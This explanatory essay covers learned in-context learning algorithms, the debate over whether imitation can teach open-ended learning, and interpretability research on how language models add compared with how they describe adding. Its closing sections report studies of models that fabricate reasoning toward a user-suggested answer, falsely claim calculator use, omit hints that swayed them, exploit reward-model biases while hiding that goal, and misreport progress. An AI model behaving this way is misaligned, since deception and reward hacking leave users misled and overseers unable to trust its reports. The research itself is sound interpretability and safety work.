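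$$w_{\ell+1} = w_\ell + \sum_i \left( R_{i+1} + \gamma \, w_\ell \cdot \phi_{i+1} - w_\ell \cdot \phi_i \right) \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ describes the state at step $i$, $R_{i+1}$ is the reward that follows, $\gamma$ is the discount, and $w_\ell$ holds the estimates after $\ell$ layers. For example, if a single state always returns to itself with a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.5, the correct value is 2. The estimate is 1 after one layer, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three.

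The new study proves that these weights are among the best for the training objective, and that the estimates converge to the exact values as the number of layers increases. The weights are also optimal when the outer rule is Monte Carlo learning, which uses total rewards and not the estimate for the next state. So the inner procedure can use a method that the outer rule doesn't. The proof doesn't establish that training always finds these weights, since others may be equally good. It also applies to linear attention, and its convergence result assumes that the input lists every state and its exact transition probabilities.

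Wang and colleagues contrast this with supervised pretraining, also known as algorithm distillation. In that approach, researchers record an agent's whole learning history, from its first poor attempts to its final skill, and train a transformer to predict the agent's next action. Wang and colleagues don't find it surprising that the transformer behaves like a learning algorithm, because it was trained to copy one. In an experiment by Laskin and colleagues, such a transformer kept improving on slot-machine problems where the best choices were the opposite of those in training.

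### Fast weights, self-made training data and notes

Several designs blur the line between weights and activations.

Fast weights, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s, are connections that a network changes while it processes an input. Linear attention can work this way by keeping a running total of $\eta \, y_i x_i$ instead of comparing the query with each example. The pair (1, 2) adds 0.4 and (2, 4) adds 1.6, for a total of 2. Multiplying this total by the query, 3, gives 6 as before. The total is an activation because it starts afresh with each input, but it multiplies the query as a weight would.

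Some newer layers run gradient descent as they process text. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun and colleagues (2024) give a layer a small model and update it by a gradient step for each new piece of text. With one weight, the pair (1, 2) again raises it from 0 to 0.4. The model then predicts 0.8 for an input of 2, so the error on the pair (2, 4) is 3.2, the weight rises to 1.68, and the prediction for 3 is 5.04. Unlike the Hebbian total, this update takes into account what the layer has already learned. Engineers built the rule into the layer, so this is a clear case of a network that uses gradient descent within its forward pass. Ordinary training still determines where the small model starts and what it learns to predict.

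Other systems change a model's ordinary weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues introduced SEAL, in which a language model reads a passage and writes its own training examples about it. Training software updates the model on those examples, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The model learns to write useful examples through reinforcement learning, which rewards examples that lead to better answers, but the software still computes the weight changes. After many updates in a row, the model tended to forget earlier passages.

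An agent can also learn by keeping notes, without any change to its weights. If a user mentions a favourite colour, the agent can write it to a file and look it up in a later conversation.

| System | What changes during use | What computes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with examples in its input | Activations | The forward pass |
| Network with fast weights | A temporary set of connections | The forward pass |
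| Layer that trains as it reads | The weights of a small inner model | Gradient steps within the forward pass |
| SEAL | The model's ordinary weights | Training software, using data the model wrote |
| Agent with notes | A file | The model, over many forward passes |

The online essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack this ability because they remember nothing from one conversation to the next. By this definition, an agent and its file of notes might together learn continually even though the agent's network does not. People disagree about whether notes are enough.

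### Whether imitation can teach open-ended learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that no practical amount of imitation can teach a network to learn in an open-ended way. He doesn't count keeping track of new facts as this kind of learning. His examples of open-ended learning are AlphaZero, which went from random to expert play in board games without human games to copy, and people, who invented language and science without anyone to learn them from. In both cases, new ideas build on earlier ones and permanent changes accumulate.

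Byrnes imagines a transformer that trains by watching a deep Q-network learn to play *Breakout* from scratch. Engineers then fix the transformer's weights and let it continue the game by predicting the next move. The Q-network would go on improving for millions of moves. Byrnes thinks that the transformer would not, for these reasons:

1. The Q-network improves because its learning rule changes its weights millions of times, and each change builds on the ones before.
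2. The transformer's weights are fixed, so it would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in its activations.
3. A forward pass has a limited number of layers, so it can carry out only a few steps that depend on one another.
4. There is no practical shortcut for finding out where millions of learning steps lead, other than carrying them out.

He accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. The temporal-difference construction is consistent with this, because it needs another layer for each further round of learning.

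The main reply is that a language model isn't limited to one forward pass. It can write down a conclusion and read it back, so later passes can build on earlier ones. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data and then put a linear algebra textbook in its input. Most sentences in the book make sense only to a reader who already understands earlier concepts. A student could learn those concepts along the way because her brain changes as she reads. According to Byrnes, the model would have to work them all out again in every forward pass, and it couldn't understand its own notes any better than the book.

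Defenders of the reply think a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, so it could grasp a new concept quickly when that concept came up again. Reinforcement learning on long tasks might reward this. The disagreement is about whether text can convey a new concept well enough for a network to build on it, and nobody has run the linear algebra experiment.

Another objection is that the problem lies in the transformer, not in imitation. A recurrent network with a very large internal state could keep updating that state for as long as it runs, just as a learning rule updates weights. Byrnes agrees that this is possible in principle but doubts that training would find such a solution or that it would run efficiently. One respondent reported an informal test in which a small recurrent network learned to imitate a standard method for choosing between slot machines.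 The network had trained on 50-step games and kept learning for 100 steps. This does extend beyond the training data, but the method it copied only needs a few running totals.

Byrnes also doubts the evidence from algorithm distillation. A transformer that reaches a high score sooner than its teacher may have learned good moves from the teacher instead of learning how to learn. He proposes stopping the teacher's recorded history well before the teacher reaches its best play. If the transformer has learned how to learn, it should then discover strategies absent from that history. The experiments with reversed slot machines are some evidence of learning to learn, but on much simpler tasks than Byrnes has in mind.

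Byrnes's conclusion also doesn't cover systems like SEAL, where software keeps changing the weights after deployment. One critic suggested that imitation could instead select the best member of a family of learning algorithms, which would then update its own weights. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle. His argument is convincing for a single forward pass with fixed weights, but it doesn't settle what a model can do with long notes or occasional retraining.

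### The comparison with evolution

Evolution produced the human brain, which then learns by itself. By analogy, gradient descent might produce a network that learns by itself, using a method that no programmer designed or understands. In an earlier essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes considered it unlikely that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like general ability, would arise this way. He prefers a comparison in which the genome corresponds to the program that engineers write, and a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to training.

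One of Byrnes's reasons is that people designed every well-known learning algorithm directly, and he expected this to continue. In-context learning is an obvious counterexample, since training produced it. He later added a note that GPT-3 learns, in a sense, as information passes through its layers, but he doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI.

A second reason is that if the inner system has to learn about the world from scratch, each trial could take weeks or months, and the outer search would get very little information from which to design a learning method. Starting the inner system with knowledge avoids the delay, but the more a network already knows, the less it gains from being able to learn. Developers would also have to solve the same problem twice, because both the training software and the trained network would need a way to build new understanding. Byrnes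 thought it more likely that developers would keep the training software running while people use the system.

Gibson and colleagues' networks show that this conflict between knowing and learning is real and can be solved. When there were too many chains to store, the networks had to learn from each sequence instead. Byrnes describes a similar limit in evolution, since the genome is far too small to hold what an adult knows, so the brain has to learn it. But estimating how often one state follows another is much simpler than building a new field of knowledge, and the experiment doesn't show whether more varied training would be enough for that.

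Byrnes's last reason is efficiency. Programmers who understand a method can fit it to the hardware, for example by using a computer's memory directly. A network that discovers the same method has to build it from the operations in its architecture, which could make it many times slower. Byrnes allows for exceptions when the method suits the architecture. The gradient step is one such exception, because a single attention layer can compute it with the multiplications it already performs. A method that needs thousands of sequential steps would be a much worse fit for a transformer.

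## Strategies a language model states and strategies it carries out

When asked how it solved a problem, a language model usually gives a clear answer, but the answer may be wrong because describing a method and using one are separate abilities. The model can use a method inside a single forward pass, or by writing out steps and reading them back in later passes.

| | Where it takes place | For 36 + 59 |
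|---|---|---|
| Procedure inside a forward pass | Activations, before the next piece of text appears | The model writes 95 with no working |
| Procedure in written reasoning | Text that later forward passes read | The model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", then uses that 1 to add the tens |
| Description of a procedure | Text about how the model got an answer | After writing 95, the model explains that it carried the 1 |

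A sentence about carrying could belong to either of the last two rows. It could have helped to produce the answer only if it came before the answer.

### How language models add

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They built a simplified copy of the model from more interpretable parts, called features, and mapped which features affected which others. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One used the rough sizes of the numbers and produced an estimate near 92. The other used only the last digits and looked up that 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5.

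The approximate sum and the last digit are together enough to determine the answer. If "near 92" means anything from 88 to 97, then 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5, so the model never has to carry. This is similar to the overlapping lists that small networks use for modular addition.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced the longer conversation and found the same two paths.

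The model also uses the last-digit path when the text contains no written sum. The feature for "6 and 9" was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature. However, the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the simplified copy does not capture everything the model does.

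Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar mixture of partial rules in four other models. In Llama3-8B, about 200 units per layer in the middle and late layers were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. Many of these units responded to a simple pattern. For example, one unit responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the score of every answer in that range. Each unit adds a little to the scores of some answers, and the correct answer, 158, gets the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important units to a pattern they had defined.

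They then switched off all the units for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. Switching off units that matched several patterns in the same problem reduced accuracy much more. The model made mistakes because the matching units gave the correct answer less support, not because there were too few of them. Problems it got wrong had slightly more matching units on average.

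Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorize sums nor use a robust algorithm. That conclusion depends partly on what counts as an algorithm. A set of units that each support a range of answers is still a procedure, as are the overlapping lists for modular addition. But the units in Llama3-8B miss some cases and vary in strength, which is a good reason to call them heuristics.

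In Pythia-6.9B, the units that mattered at the end of training already accounted for most of these heuristics' effect at each earlier stage the researchers examined, starting from the first one at which the model did arithmetic well. The heuristics therefore did not replace an earlier method.

### Models that write one digit at a time

Nikankin and colleagues studied models that treat a number such as 158 as a single token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes in one step. They warn that a model with a separate token for each digit might work differently. Two studies from 2026 examined such models.

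Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it needs to know about any carry before it has written the digits that produce it. The researchers propose that it estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

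Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, $r_2$ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. Rounding $\Phi$ down gives the carry. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so $\Phi$ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. A small error in this estimate doesn't change the carry, but if $\Phi$ were 1.98, the same error could change it from 1 to 2.

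The model's mistakes fit this account. It was often wrong by exactly one, and its errors clustered where $\Phi$ was close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues also corrected some wrong answers using information decoded from the activations. However, much of their evidence comes from probes and plots of the final layer, not from interventions.

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) reports interventions on Gemma4-12B with the model's written reasoning turned off. Twenty-two directions in the model's activations largely controlled its answer. Replacing the values along these directions with those from another problem made the model write that problem's full answer 69% to 86% of the time, depending on the type of problem.

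Nine of these directions affect which digit the model is about to write, and the other 13 hold the number without affecting that digit much. Suppose the answer is 52 and the researchers insert the part of 57 held in those 13 directions. The model still writes 5, but should then write 7 instead of 2. In tests with pairs like this, the second digit changed to match the inserted number 77.6% of the time. The model therefore has information about the second digit before it writes the first.

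This differs from the school method, which starts with the ones digit. The circular patterns that Nanda and colleagues found in small networks also seem less central in Gemma4-12B, where the directions most closely aligned with such patterns accounted for 23% of the effect of swapping the number, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. The carry-like quantity in Qwen3-4B and the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku might be different methods, or descriptions of similar methods at different levels. No study has applied the same tests to both models.

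### Why a model can explain carrying without doing it

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition differently from how it learned to add. Before adapting a language model for conversation, a developer trains it to predict each next token in a huge amount of text. That text includes many explanations of addition, nearly all written by or for people who add by carrying. The model predicts such text better if it learns that "carried the 1" often follows "6 + 9 = 15".

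A language model's training text contains explanations of how to add as well as sums with their answers. Training strengthens whatever calculation makes the correct answer more likely. That calculation may involve estimating the sum's rough size and finding its last digit. The training objective does not depend on whether the model's explanation matches the activations that produced its answer. A model could therefore learn to explain addition and to add very well without its explanation drawing on its calculation.

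A model's explanation of itself might be true even if the internal state it describes did not help to produce it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned to say so. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes counting a self-report as introspection only if the internal state it describes helps to produce it.

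By this standard, the evidence is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* finds that models can report their internal states accurately, but do so inconsistently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Song and colleagues that compared models' judgements about grammar with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

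Developers could try to train models directly so that the strategies they state match the ones they carry out. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether a model can learn to describe its own internal mechanisms, and whether it does so better than other models trained to describe them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that even a clear advantage would not establish introspection in the psychological sense, because a model's layers already work with its own activations, while another model must first learn to translate them. This objection matters little to someone who wants accurate explanations, since an explanation can be useful and causally connected to the calculation without resembling human introspection.

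### Which internal contents a model can report

Even without special training, some of a model's activations are much easier for it to report than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding the easily reported ones. For each token, the lens finds a direction in the activations that, on average over many texts, makes the model more likely to write that token now or later. Most of the paper's experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

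In a simple test, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model named rugby.

To report a concept, the model relies mainly on a small part of the concept's representation. The directions that the lens finds account for only 6% to 7% of the variation in a typical concept's representation. Swapping this part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, while swapping the rest did so only 5% of the time.

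The same part supports some kinds of silent reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In other problems, replacing an unspoken intermediate concept often changed the answer to match. For example, when the question was how many legs an animal that spins webs has, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to 6.

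But a model can also use information without having it available to report. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model text with lines of roughly equal length. The model continued the text and broke its lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no line lengths. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. Swapping lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties then changed its answer to 65, but did not affect where it broke its lines.

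This may explain the mistaken account of 36 + 59. A model might be able to report an intermediate result such as 21 but not the process that produced it. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this sum, and they can't yet predict which tasks will depend on reportable contents. The lens is also limited to concepts with single-token names, which excludes "near 92".

### When written steps do the work

Suppose the model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before it answers. We can test whether it is now using the school method by changing the text and letting the model continue. If we replace the 1 with a 2, a model that follows the written steps should add 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 and answer 105, while one that worked out the answer separately should still answer 95. The test isn't perfect, because a model that normally relies on its written steps might correct the mistake.

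Another test leaves the text alone and prevents a later step from reading an earlier one. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, measure the effect as

$$\Delta = \text{loss with the earlier step blocked} - \text{normal loss}$$

where the loss is the prediction error on the later step. If the model uses the carry, blocking it should increase the error more than blocking an irrelevant part of the text.

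Researchers trained a small model from scratch, using only next-token prediction, on written solutions that follow GASING, an Indonesian method for teaching arithmetic from left to right. The model solved over 80% of new problems. Tests suggest that it first learned to follow the written procedure and could later recall intermediate results without working through every step. A model can therefore keep writing the same steps while depending on them less.

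Even a model that passes these tests doesn't use the school method for every part of the calculation. It still has to work out 6 + 9 inside a forward pass, perhaps by looking it up. A student who has memorized her addition table does much the same, so this is a poor reason to deny that the model is carrying digits. The school method describes how the steps fit together, and each step can have its own procedure.

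Dependence between steps also doesn't prove that the reasoning led to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to work out five times the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and told it that a person had got 4. The model worked backward, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. It wrote 0.8 as the cosine and then multiplied by 5. The last step may well have used the written 0.8, but the 0.8 came from the suggested answer. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new number.

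In another case, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, though their method could have missed one. In a third, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. It computed the square root of 64 and reached the correct answer whatever number the person suggested. Written reasoning therefore counts as a real derivation only if it depends on the problem and each step connects to the next.

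Researchers have measured how often models' explanations leave out something that influenced their answers. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a related result by Turpin and colleagues. When the correct option always came first in the examples, models tended to choose the first option and then give other reasons for their choice.

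These figures come from older models and measure whether the reasoning mentions a particular influence. They don't show that the other written steps are useless. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that such steps can help a model reach its answer. When they suppressed the contents that the lens identifies, the model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its reasoning than if it had to answer directly. They think the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

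### How training after pretraining changes strategies

Developers usually adapt a pretrained model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the update makes each token of an example solution more likely given the text before it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and a program or another model scores them. As with the Sokoban agent's moves, the update makes the tokens in better-than-average solutions more likely and those in worse ones less likely.

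Suppose a model is adding 59 to another number. It uses the school method 30% of the time, guesses 60% of the time, and the other 10% of the time rounds 59 up to 60 and subtracts 1 at the end. The school method and rounding always give the right answer, and guessing never does. The table shows the average change to each score per unit of learning rate, assuming each strategy has its own adjustable score.

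| Strategy | Starting probability | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on examples of rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 30% | +0.18 | −0.30 |
| Rounding | 10% | +0.06 | +0.90 |
| Guessing | 60% | −0.24 | −0.60 |

Reinforcement learning strengthens both successful methods, but it strengthens the school method more because the model tries it more often. Fine-tuning strengthens rounding and weakens everything else, including the school method, which also works. Reinforcement learning could not strengthen a fourth strategy that the model never tried, but fine-tuning on examples of it could.

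In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) connect this difference to forgetting. They found that reinforcement learning damages a model's older abilities less than fine-tuning does, even when both reach similar accuracy on a new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. They measured this distance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities.

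In the example, a model that always rounds is at a distance of $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.3$ from the original model, and one that always uses the school method is at $\ln(1/0.3) = 1.2$. Fine-tuning on examples of the school method would also end at 1.2, so the choice of examples matters as well as the update. Similarly, when Shenfeld and colleagues chose training examples to keep the distance as small as possible in a small test case, the model forgot even less with fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning.

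The starting probabilities also affect which strategies reinforcement learning can develop. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-3B improved far more than Llama-3.2-3B under the same training. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its results (verification) and abandon failing approaches (backtracking), while Llama rarely did either.

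Fine-tuning Llama on examples of such behaviour before reinforcement learning allowed it to catch up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as those with right ones, as long as they contained the behaviour. Llama apparently needed to try the behaviour often enough for reward to strengthen it.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They gave the models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better than the originals with one attempt, but solved fewer problems with many. They concluded that this training mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. By contrast, fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's solutions could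 add new reasoning patterns.

Given many attempts, a model is likely to solve even some problems it rarely gets right. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Some of those successes may come from faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number, although Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand. Making a rare strategy common is also an improvement for someone who needs one reliable answer.

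*ProRL* (2025), an Nvidia study, challenged the stronger claim that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond the original model. After much longer training on more varied tasks, the trained model solved some problems that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. This doesn't contradict the table, because a long solution has many steps, and reward can first strengthen a partial strategy, making the model more likely to try a better one. Whether reinforcement learning selects strategies or adds them therefore depends on how long training lasts, and on whether a new combination of familiar steps counts as a new strategy.

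These studies mostly classify strategies by what the models write or by whether they succeed. A model can write that it is checking its work without the check affecting its answer, so the tests for written carrying also apply to verification and backtracking.

Lindsey and colleagues studied the internal features of a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. The model was first trained on invented reports about the biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during reinforcement learning, and then learned to exploit some of these biases through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also began to exploit biases that appeared only in the reports, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features related to these biases lowered the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

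The model had apparently learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models. It had also learned a more specific habit of recommending chocolate in recipes, which depended only weakly on the general strategy. Because the training combined both methods, the result doesn't show which method was responsible. The training also penalized the model for mentioning the biases, so it learned to hide its strategy and kept using it.

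Training a model to describe principles can also change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about principles such as honesty when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it, without interruptions, on tasks where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. The model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honest" from the trained model's activations raised the score to 0.22. The same change had no effect on the original model.

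A model's descriptions and its behaviour can share activations, at least for concepts such as honesty. Arithmetic may be different. If a model adds using representations it can't report, training it to describe carrying might improve the description without changing how it adds.
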